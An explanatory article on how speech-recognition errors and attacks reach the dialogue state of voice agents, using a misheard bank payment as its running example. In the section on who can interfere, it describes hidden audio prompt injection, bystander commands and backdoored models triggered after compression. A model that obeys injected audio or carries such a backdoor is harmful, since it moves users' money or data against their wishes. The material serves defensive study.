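# Security and privacy of spoken dialogue systems: how speech recognition errors and attacks reach the dialogue manager

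## From spoken words to actions, and who can interfere

A spoken dialogue system is software that converses with a person by voice to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers were working on speech recognition for automated call centres in the 1970s. Apple released Siri, the first commercial voice assistant, in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant had followed by 2016 (Bispham, 2020, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*).

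Some of these systems can now act through other software, for instance by changing a booking or an account, and financial firms have started to offer AI assistants that customers can bank through. The British bank Zopa moved into AI voice banking in September 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026). Two months later, the Canadian firm Wealthsimple launched an assistant that can help customers move money and place trades, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026).

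A spoken dialogue system acts on its own record of what the user wants, which it builds from sound. A noisy line, a stranger with a loudspeaker, or a company that supplied a tampered model can put a wrong value into that record. The record also contains facts about the speaker, so it raises privacy concerns as well as security ones.

### The path of one turn

When a caller tells a bank's voice agent, "Send fifty pounds to Leicester Gym," a microphone turns the sound into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Software then filters the signal, finds where speech starts and stops (endpoint detection), and cuts the speech into short overlapping frames. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a workflow that converts each frame into a list of numbers describing how the sound's energy is spread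 across frequencies.

The speech recogniser (ASR, for automatic speech recognition) turns those numbers into text, the transcript. In the classical design, which Bispham traces to the 1980s, it searches for the word sequence W that gives the largest value of this product, where X stands for the acoustic measurements:

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor comes from an acoustic model and gives the probability of these sounds if the speaker had said W. The second comes from a language model and gives the probability of W as a sentence, before any sound arrives. Neural networks have since replaced the older statistics in both models, but the formula still explains how the payment request can be misrecognised. "Leicester" and "Lester" sound the same, as do "Gym" and "Jim". No acoustic model can separate them, so the result depends on the language model, whose training text may well mention people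 called Lester or Jim more often than gyms in Leicester. "Fifty" and "fifteen" differ in stress and in a final consonant, but a poor telephone line can hide the difference. In this example, the recogniser writes "Send fifteen pounds to Lester Jim."

A speech recogniser usually considers several possible transcripts. An N-best list holds the most likely ones, each with a score. A tutorial at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI (2015) places this list midway through recognition, before a further round of scoring. If the caller's real words are second or third on the list, a system that passes on only the top transcript discards them. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how some older dialogue systems avoided this by carrying competing words forward into their estimate of what the user wanted.

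The next step is language understanding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, divide into finding the domain (such as banking), finding the user's intent (such as sending money) and filling slots. A slot is one field of the request, such as the amount or the payee. The slots for a task together make up a frame. Frames date from GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system, and dominated commercial dialogue systems for more than thirty years.

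People rarely give every detail in one turn, so the system also needs a record of the slots and their current values, called the dialogue state. Dialogue state tracking updates this record after each turn. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user first asks for a cheaper restaurant and then adds "Thai food, somewhere downtown". After the second turn, the state holds price, food and area, although the user mentioned price only in the first.

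The dialogue manager, which in current systems is often a language model, keeps this state and chooses the next move. It may ask for a missing slot, ask the caller to confirm, or issue a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act (here, the bank's payment service). A response generator then words the reply, and a speech synthesiser speaks it.

### A wrong payee and a wrong amount

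After the misheard request, the bank's record looks like this.

| Slot | What the caller meant | What the state holds | What a routine check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Send money | Send money | Nothing wrong |
| Amount | £50 | £15 | A valid sum, within the balance |
| Payee | Leicester Gym | Lester Jim | No such payee on the account |

The two errors came from one sentence, but the wrong payee is much easier to catch than the wrong amount. The bank can look up the payee in a list. "Lester Jim" is not on it, so the lookup fails and the agent has a reason to ask again. (A lenient search might match the name to a saved contact called Jim Lester, which would be worse than failing.) There is no such list for amounts. Fifteen pounds is as valid as fifty, so the wrong amount goes through without an error.

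The agent reports that it cannot find Lester Jim, so the caller repeats "Leicester Gym", and this time the recogniser transcribes it correctly. The tracker replaces the payee but leaves the amount at £15, because nobody has mentioned the amount again. The record is now complete and plausible, and the caller, having just corrected the agent, has good reason to think the request is correct.

Researchers score the transcript and the state separately. Word error rate (WER) applies to the transcript:

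WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

The caller spoke six words and the recogniser substituted three, so the word error rate (WER) is 50%. Joint goal accuracy (JGA) is the share of turns at which every slot in the dialogue state is correct. This turn counts as a failure because at least one slot is wrong.

The measures can easily give different results. If the recogniser had missed only the amount, WER would have fallen to one word in six, about 17%, but the turn would still have failed on JGA. If its only error had been "Sent" for "Send", WER would also have been 17%, probably with no harm. Xu and colleagues likewise note that, for agents in general, a mistaken name or number can change the operation even when the rest of the transcript is perfect. Average rates also hide differences between speakers, and the IJCAI tutorial noted lower WER for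 men and for native speakers.

The effect of recognition errors on a slot depends partly on the values it can take. In *Are Cascade Dialogue State Tracking Models Speaking Out of Turn*, Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues (2023) distinguish categorical slots, which have a closed set of values, from non-categorical slots, such as place names, which don't. They found that recognition errors did most of their damage to non-categorical slots and times. They also suggest testing whether a database of real entities could repair such errors. This might correct the name of the gym, but it wouldn't help with the fifty pounds.

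### Other ways to build the path

A cascade passes text from a recogniser to a language component and then to a synthesiser. Most deployed systems take this form, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), and *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) notes that developers like it because they can improve each part independently. Investigators can also inspect the transcript. In the payment example, they would find "fifteen" in the log of the recogniser's output and know where the fault arose.

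An audio-native model takes in sound directly and does not depend on a transcript. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. Some convert the sound into discrete tokens, which the language model predicts much as it predicts pieces of text. Others convert it into continuous vectors, which preserve more acoustic detail. Some designs also add a text stream that runs ahead of the audio. Audio-native models can preserve tone, emphasis and overlapping voices, which a plain transcript discards. However, according to Xu and colleagues, their intermediate decisions are harder to see.

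Models that process audio directly, without a transcript, can still mishear. In one example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), an audio-native model given a noisy request for rap music chose the right task but filled in "rock", while the recogniser in the comparison cascade correctly wrote "rap". A speech model can also behave much like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model and found Ultravox almost indistinguishable from its matched cascade, though Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The cascades did better in background noise.

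Whether a system is turn-based or full-duplex is a separate choice. A turn-based (half-duplex) system waits for the user to finish speaking. According to Lu and colleagues, older designs treated a pause of roughly 300 milliseconds as the end of the turn. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks. It processes sound in small pieces, as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds in *D2* (2026), and during each piece it may speak or stay silent. Audio-native models suit this design, but *DuplexCascade* achieves it with a cascade by cutting long turns into very short ones.

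This gain in fluency creates a risk when the system can take actions. If a caller says "Send fifty pounds, no, forty", a fast system may start preparing the payment before it hears "forty". Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. A correction that arrives after this point may require the system to cancel or undo something. They cite a full-duplex system, DuplexSLA, that produced tool calls with 85.56% accuracy after a delay of 0.648 seconds, compared with 91.33% after 2.77 seconds for a cascade. These were test calls matched against expected answers, with no real service behind them, but they give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost for speed.

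### When software reads the transcript

A person who read "Send fifteen pounds to Lester Jim" in a voicemail transcript would probably suspect that "Jim" should be "gym", and could call back to check. A dialogue manager that receives the same words has much less information for spotting the error. This is partly because research on speech recognition and research on language understanding developed largely separately, as Faruqui and Hakkani-Tür observe in *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (2021). Much of the recent work on state tracking has also assumed clean written input.

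Recognition errors can last beyond the turn in which they occur. The tracker that Druart and colleagues studied processes the whole dialogue so far at every turn, including any misheard words. An error can also complicate later turns. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that mishears a customer's name, so the identity check fails. When the customer spells out the name, the agent must combine those letters with details from another turn before it can try again.

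The text also acquires the user's authority. Whatever the microphone picks up tends to enter the conversation as something the user said. Bispham recalls a television advertisement whose spoken command activated Google's voice assistant in viewers' homes, and a demonstration in which someone outside a house opened its door by shouting a command to Siri. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, express the problem as a comparison. The system infers from the sound who spoke and to whom, and an authorisation policy then returns 1 (allow) or 0 (refuse) for the requested operation. Let â be the policy's answer for the inferred speaker and addressee, and a* its answer for the true ones. A security failure occurs when

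â = 1 and a* = 0.

This test does not count the misheard payment as a failure, because the caller was entitled to send fifteen pounds and both answers are therefore 1. The definition covers a stranger using the caller's authority but not a wrong operation requested by the right person, so identifying the speaker and recognising their words need separate safeguards.

Spoken words now also have consequences outside the conversation. A payment service carries out the call it receives, even when the call comes from a bad transcript that a reader could have ignored. Xu and colleagues distinguish between choosing a tool, executing the call, observing the new state of the account, and verifying that this state matches what the user wanted. A spoken reply can blur these steps together. For example, an agent that sends £15 to the gym and announces success has done everything except verify that this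 is what the user wanted.

Finally, the system accumulates personal information. Ye and Li's *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants* lists message history, photos and preferences among the data an assistant's database may hold. Assistants can also collect information by accident. Li and colleagues report that Siri activated and began transcribing when people nearby said "Are you serious?" The sound of a voice can help identify the speaker, regardless of the words. If an assistant keeps memory across sessions, a detail from one conversation can affect an action in another, long after the circumstances have changed.

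### Who can interfere

The misheard payment happened without an attacker, but several kinds of people could cause a similar error on purpose or exploit the data the system stores. They differ mainly in where they interfere between the spoken words and the resulting action.

An attacker in the same room or railway carriage needs the least access. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals or tool-calling logic and adds sound while the user is speaking, so that the agent processes both together. This attacker has to deal with distance, direction and imperfect timing. An attacker who makes a recording avoids these problems because the user or the agent brings the sound in. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) lists online videos, music clips and recorded conversations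 as carriers, along with the voices of other participants in a meeting and media that an agent fetches on its own from web pages or messages.

A supplier can tamper with the system before it takes its first call. Ye and Li describe language models that misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, which makes the tampering hard to find through ordinary use. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker can make the bad behaviour appear only once a developer compresses the model to fit a small device, so inspecting the original model may not reveal it.

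Another user may interfere without intending harm. On a shared speaker, a flatmate's remark can enter someone else's request, or the assistant can disclose one person's plans to another. Stored memory adds to this risk, but there is less evidence about it because, as Wang and colleagues found, researchers have tested attacks on memory mostly in text-based agents and rarely in ones that listen. The service provider can access the data without an attack, since it typically runs the servers that receive the speech. The risk depends on what it keeps, how it reuses the data and who else obtains it.

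| Who | What they can reach | What harm can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A person nearby | The microphone, while the system is listening | A false or altered request in the user's name, such as a payment to the attacker |
| The author of played audio | Any recording, video or meeting audio that the system processes, from any distance | Hidden instructions that steer the reply, deliver a fraudulent link or trigger a tool call |
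| A model supplier | The recogniser or language model, before installation | Normal service until a trigger appears, then changed words, replies or actions |
| Another user | A shared device, its open session and its stored memory | One person's details reach another, or one person's words change another's request |
| The service provider | Recordings, transcripts, dialogue states and logs | Retention, reuse or disclosure of what users and bystanders said |

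Attackers can also bypass the microphone and the model by breaking into the device or eavesdropping on the network. Encryption does not fully prevent eavesdropping on the network. Ye and Li describe an experiment in which the sizes of encrypted packets from an Amazon Alexa device were enough to guess, well above chance, which command its owner had spoken.

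## How recognition errors enter the dialogue state and persist

A system with a low word error rate (WER) can still have an inaccurate dialogue state, because the state depends mostly on names, places, times and numbers, and many recognition errors occur in these words.

### Why a low word error rate is not enough

*OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of software that transcribes and interprets meetings, found that names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the places where a recogniser's output differed from the true transcript. Background material from the workplace helped mainly with names and technical terms, and less with numbers because it contained few of them.

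A recogniser can get most words right and still miss almost half the names. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested several recognisers on people from India, Indonesia and Latin America who were practising English. One, Parakeet, had a word error rate (WER) of 13–21% but transcribed only 53–55% of names correctly. A recogniser with a lower WER can also be worse at names. On the Indian speakers, Qwen3-Omni had a lower WER than OpenAI's Whisper (7.1% against 9.6%) but got slightly fewer names right (76.6% against 78.6%). Another model generated most of the reference transcripts, and the scoring required exact spelling, so some of the names counted as missed may be harmless variants.

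The gap carries over into the dialogue state. Vendrame, Yusuf and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Speech and Text Training*, compared versions of a tracker that takes in audio directly. Two versions had almost the same WER on spoken travel and restaurant requests, 10.3% and 10.2%. The first had an error rate of 46.1% on names and similar values, and a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 19.0%. The second, which was trained on speech from the same collection as the test requests, had an error rate of 14.8% on those values and a JGA of 28.6%. The first was trained on written dialogues from that collection, but its speech training data came from a different one.

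JGA magnifies these errors because one wrong slot fails the whole turn. Suppose that a state has eight slots, that each is correct 95% of the time, and that errors in different slots are independent. The probability that all eight are correct is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

A tracker that gets 19 out of 20 slots right therefore fails a third of its turns. With twenty slots, joint goal accuracy (JGA) falls to 36%. Real errors tend to cluster, since a burst of noise may spoil several slots at once, so JGA is somewhat higher in practice than the formula predicts. JGA also ignores how much an error matters, so a wrong parking preference fails a turn just as a wrong payee does.

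### Trackers built for text

Much of the evidence on spoken state tracking comes from the Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC), public competitions in which teams build systems for the same dialogues. For the tenth challenge, DSTC10, Kim, Liu and colleagues recorded 107 conversations about tourism in San Francisco (*How Robust R U?*, 2021). Their recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 24% and transcribed "price range" as "pressure engine". A tracker trained on written dialogues had a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 54% on written test dialogues and 0.43% on the recordings, or about four correct turns out of 936.

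Recognition errors caused only part of that drop. When Kim and colleagues gave the tracker accurate human transcripts, its score for filling in slots (F1, which combines missed and invented values) rose only from 43% to 49%, compared with 91% on the written test. The rest of the loss came from other differences, such as the move to a new city and the looser way people speak, so a poor result on speech does not directly measure how badly the recogniser performed.

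DSTC11 (2023) allowed a cleaner comparison. It used a spoken version of MultiWOZ, a large collection of written dialogues about travel and leisure in Cambridge, England. The organisers replaced the place names in the test dialogues and shifted the times so that trackers couldn't succeed by memorising common answers. Druart and colleagues paired the same tracker with three recognisers and tested it on human speech.

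| Source of the text | WER | JGA |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 16.41% | 23.9% |
| Conformer-Transducer | 10.00% | 27.1% |
| Whisper | 8.04% | 29.3% |
| True transcripts | 0% | 50.4% |

Halving the word error rate, from about 16% to 8%, raised joint goal accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points and left a gap of 21 points. The tracker usually identified which slots the user had mentioned but filled them with the wrong values. Compared with true transcripts, precision fell by about 18% for slots with open-ended values, such as names and destinations, by 10% for times, and by 1% for slots with a fixed set of values.

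Druart and colleagues closed about a quarter of the gap without correcting any misrecognised words. They rewrote the recogniser's output in the format of the tracker's training data, for example by putting all times into one style, and JGA rose from 29.3% to 34.4%. These figures are dated, since they come from small models from 2023, but later work has found the same weakness with names.

### How one error outlasts its turn

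Some trackers, such as the models in *Is one brick enough to break the wall* (2023), take the previous dialogue state as input and update it. A wrong value, like the £15 in the misheard payment, then stays until a later turn changes it. Other trackers, like Druart and colleagues', reprocess the whole conversation at every turn and are likely to repeat the mistake.

In two tests, recognition errors in earlier turns substantially reduced accuracy on later ones. Druart and colleagues gave their tracker true transcripts of every earlier turn but left recognition errors in the current one, and JGA rose from 34.0% to 40.1%. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a model that takes the current turn as audio and reads its own transcripts of earlier turns. Replacing those transcripts with a true record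 of what the user had said raised JGA on spoken MultiWOZ from 18.2% to 27.1%.

A persistent error also counts against joint goal accuracy (JGA) in every turn until the tracker corrects it. If a tracker gets one slot wrong in the third of ten turns and never corrects it, eight turns are scored as wrong. A low JGA may therefore reflect a few lasting errors, many new ones, or both.

Errors can also feed back into the recogniser. Some newer recognisers use a language model that takes the conversation so far as input, which helps them recognise a name that has already come up. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that name is wrong in *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR*. They synthesised Mandarin requests containing 250 target names and varied only the preceding exchange. When the earlier transcript contained a similar-sounding wrong name and the assistant's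 reply repeated it, Qwen3-Omni recognised 67.6% of the target names, down from 74.0% with no history. Step-Audio-2-mini recognised 52.8%, down from 67.2%.

When the assistant's reply used the correct name instead, recognition rose to 96.0% and 90.0%, even though the error was still in the earlier transcript. In the payment example, an agent that replies "I can't find Lester Jim" may therefore make the next attempt at "Leicester Gym" harder to recognise. Training on conversations with such errors raised the two models' recognition of names to about 77% despite the repeated error, and to 83% and 81% when they received the earlier speech instead of its transcript.

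*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found little sign that capable language models notice bad transcripts in Korean question answering, even when warned. Recognition errors reduced accuracy by similar amounts across language models, although some models were much better at the task overall. Telling four models that the text might contain recognition errors changed their share of exactly correct answers by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points. A single wrong character could turn the question into a different one. A language model would have the same problem with "Send fifteen pounds", because nothing in the sentence suggests that the caller said "fifty".

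### Recent results on recorded conversations

Spoken MultiWOZ is limited as a test because people typed the original dialogues and the training speech is synthetic. *SpokenWOZ* (2023) introduced 249 hours of recorded conversations between people. They make up 5,700 dialogues, with 1,000 set aside for testing. The dialogues average about 36 turns, compared with 13 in MultiWOZ, so an early error can affect many more later turns. The best system in the paper reached a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 25.65%.

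Several later systems connect a speech encoder, which converts sound into vectors, to a language model that writes the dialogue state. They differ in what they keep from earlier turns. In *The Speech-LLM Takes It All*, El Ghazal, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2025) gave the language model the audio of the entire conversation, so that it never relied on its own earlier transcripts. They also tried compressing each turn into a few vectors.

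| System | What it keeps from earlier turns | JGA, about 1 billion parameters | JGA, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedláček and colleagues, cascade | Text | 30.74% | Not reported |
| Sedláček and colleagues, audio input | Text | 34.66% | 42.17% (9 billion) |
| Vendrame and colleagues | Text | 36.3% | 43.0% (12 billion) |
| El Ghazal and colleagues, compressed | Ten vectors per turn | 36.49% | 43.16% (9 billion) |
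| El Ghazal and colleagues, full | All the audio | 39.32% | 45.52% (9 billion) |

The comparison within El Ghazal and colleagues' own experiments is the most informative because it holds model size and training data fixed. Under exact scoring, their small model reached 32.06% with a text history and 36.29% with a spoken one, a gain they attribute partly to less error propagation. Compressing each turn to one vector lowered the result to 30.99%, so a good record of the sound has to be fairly detailed. More detail makes the input longer, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length. They had to limit how much spoken history the 9-billion-parameter version received.

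Every version did well in the first five turns, declined quickly after that, and approached zero by turn 40. Persistent errors are only one cause of the decline, because the state also gains slots as a conversation goes on. The calculation with twenty slots shows how much this alone can lower JGA. The hardest slots held personal details such as names, identity numbers and email addresses, which callers often spell out over several turns.

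Most of the published scores also rely on more lenient matching than a payment system could tolerate. The table's cascade result uses exact scoring, but the other rows allow approximate matches on names, which typically adds about three points. El Ghazal and colleagues accept a name if it is at least 90% similar to the right one. "Huntington" differs from "Huntingdon" by one letter in ten, so it would count as correct, but a system that confused them would book a train ticket to the wrong place.

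Even with this allowance, the best system in the table gets at least one slot wrong in more than half of its turns. These are all small models by current standards, and larger ones may do better, though general ability doesn't guarantee it. Vendrame and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, to do the same task without special training, and it reached 26.5%. They advise caution with that comparison because the result depends on the prompt's wording.

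### Keeping several possibilities open

An older approach is to avoid settling on one transcript too early. The tracker keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value of a slot, and revises it after every turn. If b(v) is the current belief in value v, and P(o | v) is the likelihood of the new sound if v is what the user wants, then

new b(v) = P(o | v) × b(v) / total,

where "total" is the sum of these products over all the values, so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

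Suppose that the bank's agent asks for the amount twice and considers only "fifty" and "fifteen", which start out equally likely. On the first answer, the recogniser scores them 0.6 and 0.4. Treating the scores as likelihoods, belief in "fifty" becomes 60%. On the second answer, the scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The products are 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for "fifty" and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for "fifteen", so belief in "fifty" is now

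0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12) ≈ 78%.

Together, the two uncertain answers give a more confident estimate. The method can also correct a wrong first guess. If the first scores had been 0.4 for "fifty" and 0.6 for "fifteen", the second answer would still have put "fifty" ahead, at 61%. A system that kept only the top transcript from each answer would have had one transcript for each amount and no way to choose between them.

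Many recogniser scores are not true likelihoods because they already include the language model's estimate of how common words are, so multiplying them across turns counts that estimate more than once. The tracker must also allow for people changing their minds. In DSTC2, the second challenge in the series, callers could start by asking for Chinese food and end up wanting Italian, so a tracker that had built up a high probability for "Chinese" needed a way to lower it.

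The calculation above is the kind used by generative trackers, which model how a user's goal produces the words the system receives. Williams, Raux and Henderson describe in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* how the early challenges moved the field towards discriminative trackers, which learn from examples to predict the state directly. These trackers could use the recogniser's output, including its alternatives and scores, as input.

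Alternative transcripts help only if they contain the correct words. In DSTC10, Kim and colleagues ran their tracker on combinations of transcripts from ten-item N-best lists and pooled the values it found, which improved results slightly. Choosing the best transcript from each list would have lowered WER only from 24.09% to 21.89%, so for most errors the lists did not contain the correct words.

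A word confusion network can hold many more possibilities than an N-best list. It divides an utterance into short stretches of time and lists the competing words for each, with their scores. For the payment request, it might contain "fifty/fifteen", "Leicester/Lester" and "Gym/Jim". Those three pairs cover eight different sentences, which an N-best list would have to include separately.

Jagfeld and Vu (2017), in *Encoding Word Confusion Networks with Recurrent Neural Networks for Dialog State Tracking*, built a tracker that read word confusion networks from DSTC2. For each time interval in turn, it processed every candidate word separately and combined the results in proportion to the words' scores. The best single transcript contained 69.8% of the slot names and values that users had spoken, the ten best transcripts together contained 75.6%, and the confusion network contained 82.4%.

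This extra coverage improved tracking only slightly. The full networks held about 125 words each, compared with four in a typical top transcript, and much of this was noise. Accuracy on the user's goals was 63.6% with the single transcript and 63.7% with the network. After Jagfeld and Vu removed the lowest-scoring words from the network, accuracy rose to 65.2%. Accuracy with the single transcript alone varied by more than this between training runs, from 58.7% to 66.6%. A related tracker reached 78.3% on true transcripts.

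Audio-native models offer another way to avoid committing early to a transcript. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, a recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" in heavy noise, so the language model in the cascade had to work from the wrong word. A model that processed the audio directly could often recover the intended task in such cases, though it also made mistakes.

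### Correcting the text and training on mistakes

Developers can also try to repair the transcript or the slot values. Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2023) did both in their DSTC11 entry, described in *Adapting Text-based Dialogue State Tracker for Spoken Dialogues*. A language model trained on pairs of recogniser output and true text first rewrote the transcript, and the tracker then filled in the slots. Finally, software replaced misspelled names in the slots with the closest entry in a list drawn from Wikipedia.

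Transcript correction lowered the share of sentences with any error from 58.7% to 22.0%, ignoring special characters, but it improved the dialogue state surprisingly little. On synthetic speech, matching names against the list raised JGA from 26.2% to 34.1%, extra training dialogues raised it to 40.3%, and correction then added only 1.3 points. The gain was small partly because the earlier steps had already fixed some of the errors that correction would have caught. But as the WER figures also suggest, most of the words it repaired were probably not ones that the dialogue state depends on.

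Yoon and colleagues' entry came third, scoring 40.2% on synthetic test speech and 31.9% on human speech, where the winning entry scored 39.5%. Names remained the main difficulty, and Yoon and colleagues' system had an error rate of 54.5% on the taxi destination.

Correction works best when the transcript is already close to the truth. Druart and colleagues found that their tracker could correct "huntington" to Huntingdon, the English town. But a tracker that can rewrite values can also spoil one that the transcript had right. In one case, it changed "boney to boyd" to "boisey to boise".

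*RECOVER* (2026) adds more safeguards to this step. It obtains several transcripts of the same audio from one recogniser, since each may get different names right. It then retrieves possible names from a list, merges the transcripts and proposes a limited set of edits, which fixed rules and a second language model must approve. The method needs no access to the recogniser's internals, so a company could use it with a third-party service. Like the other methods that depend on a list, it helps little when the misheard value is an ordinary amount.

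Another approach leaves the transcript alone and trains the tracker to handle errors. Druart and colleagues tried inserting, deleting and replacing letters in the slot values of their training data. They also tried running a recogniser on speech synthesised from text, which produces more realistic mistakes. Random errors often fall on words that don't affect the dialogue state, so *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2024) targets the words that do. The method gives a language model examples of real recognition errors and has it add similar ones to each training sentence. It then marks the slot values and has the model replace them with similar-sounding misspellings.

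With a low-accuracy recogniser, a tracker trained on these sentences got 51.1% of names right, up from 45.8%, and its JGA rose from 29.9% to 32.4%. In noisy audio, training on errors aimed at slot values reduced the number of wrong and missing values. However, a tracker that learns to recover names from garbled words can sometimes find one that isn't there, and the number of values it invented for slots nobody had mentioned rose from 1,899 to 2,000. That was still slightly below the number without any added errors.

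### Checking a value against the sound

A text-only correction step can't check a doubtful value against the audio. *AVERT* (Lee and Pfister, 2026) adds a check against the audio to an existing tracker. The base model takes the current turn's audio and produces a transcript and a first version of the state. A second language model, the editor, revises that state using the transcripts of all the turns so far. AVERT then collects every value either model has proposed for a slot at any turn and selects which to keep.

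The decision depends on a verifier, a small neural network that takes the audio of one turn, a slot and a candidate value, and estimates from 0 to 1 how well the audio supports that value. Each time one of the two models proposes a value, AVERT adds the verifier's estimate for that turn to the value's score. For example, "Leicester", proposed four times with an average estimate of 0.8, would score 3.2, while "Lester", proposed twice with an average estimate of 0.3, would score 0.6.

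These weights matter because a tracker that carries a wrong name forward proposes it again at every turn, so a plain count of votes would make one mistake look like growing agreement. The verifier is meant to give less weight to proposals that the audio doesn't support.

AVERT changes the state through three operations.

| Operation | When it applies | What it does | Example from Lee and Pfister |
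|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | The slot has a value | Chooses the candidate with the highest score | Restores "Leicester" in place of "Lester" |
| Add | The slot is empty | Inserts the top candidate if its score is high enough and its first word appears in the transcript so far | Fills in the restaurant name "Anatolia" |
| Swap | The first word of the current value appears nowhere in the transcript | Replaces it with the best candidate whose first word does appear | Replaces "Jay Thornton" with "James Thornton" |

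On SpokenWOZ, the base model reached a joint goal accuracy of 33.04%, the editor raised it to 38.34%, and AVERT raised it to 40.13%. AVERT's score is close to the 39.32% that El Ghazal and colleagues' small model achieved with the full spoken history, although AVERT uses two language models of that size. The verifier added 56 milliseconds to about four seconds of processing per turn. Accuracy improved most in late turns, where persistent errors do the most harm, with a relative gain of 19.4% after turn 30 compared with 0.6% over the first five turns.

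Listening to the audio again raised JGA by only about 0.4 points, since simple counting without the verifier still reached 39.74%. Requiring values to appear in the transcript added 1.18 points. Lee and Pfister also had to restrict each operation to slots where it had helped in earlier tests. When every operation could act on every slot, AVERT overwrote many correct yes-or-no and multiple-choice values, and JGA fell to 36.53%, below that of the editor alone.

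AVERT's main limit is that it can repair a slot only if the correct value appears somewhere in the transcripts. This was true of only 21% of the 24,539 slots that the editor got wrong, and AVERT repaired 28% of those. Lee and Pfister note that the method may help less with uncommon names and under-represented accents, because a recogniser is more likely to misrecognise these in the same way every time.

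The misheard payment falls outside this limit. The caller said "fifty" only once and the recogniser transcribed it as "fifteen", so nothing would lead either model to propose £50. The swap operation would not apply because "fifteen" appears in the transcript, and the vote would select £15 because it would be the only candidate.

### When the scores are confidently wrong

Repairs that combine evidence assume that when the recogniser is wrong, the correct value still has a reasonable score or will score highest at another turn. A deliberately manipulated sound can break this assumption.

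Take the earlier belief update, in which the first answer favoured "fifty" by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose that someone has manipulated the second answer so that the recogniser scores "fifty" at 0.01 and "fifteen" at 0.99. The products are 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, and belief in "fifteen" becomes

0.396 / (0.006 + 0.396) ≈ 98.5%.

One false turn has outweighed the honest one. The system would need five more honest answers, each favouring "fifty" by 0.7 to 0.3, to put the right amount narrowly ahead again. The formula worked correctly, and 98.5% would have been the right conclusion if the scores had been accurate.

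Ordinary errors can also violate the assumption, though usually less severely. Multiplying the scores from two turns treats them as independent evidence. If a caller's accent or a bad line makes "fifty" sound like "fifteen" both times, with scores of 0.6 and then 0.7 for the wrong amount, belief in "fifteen" rises to 78%, even though the second answer only repeats the first mistake.

Other repairs have similar gaps. A correction model learns from natural or simulated mistakes, in which the wrong word usually resembles the right one. An attacker, however, can choose any amount that makes a normal sentence. AVERT's verifier uses the same speech encoder as the base model, so a sound designed to mislead that encoder might mislead both. Lee and Pfister tested AVERT on ordinary conversations, so its resistance to attack is unknown.

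A designer could limit how far any single turn can move the belief. If the scores in the manipulated turn were limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, belief in "fifteen" would reach 86% instead of 98.5%, and a system that required 95% before paying would ask the caller first. The same limit would also slow down a caller who had changed the amount and said so clearly.

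## Misheard details in voice agents that use tools

Once a dialogue manager can call tools, a misheard value can end up in a customer's account. Companies already sell such systems. Xu and colleagues cite Yuma, whose voice agent identifies callers, asks for a spoken confirmation, and then changes addresses, cancels orders or issues refunds. Choosing the right tool doesn't help if the value is wrong. In an example from *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, the model picks the correct tool for rescheduling a delivery but gives it a garbled value.

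Most evidence on these systems comes from tests in which software plays the caller. The simulated caller has a goal, such as returning a purchase, and talks to the agent in a synthetic voice. The testers then compare the agent's tool calls, or the resulting database, with the correct outcome.

### How a misheard name blocks a call

A voice agent usually has to verify a caller's identity before it can access an account, and it does this with names and numbers, which speech recognisers often get wrong. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes VAmoS Energy, a test that takes place on the billing line of a fictional utility. The caller must give an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as a postal code. A verification tool reports whether the details match and, if they don't, how many attempts remain, and it locks after three failures. Until the tool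 finds a match, the code of every other account tool blocks access, whatever the language model does.

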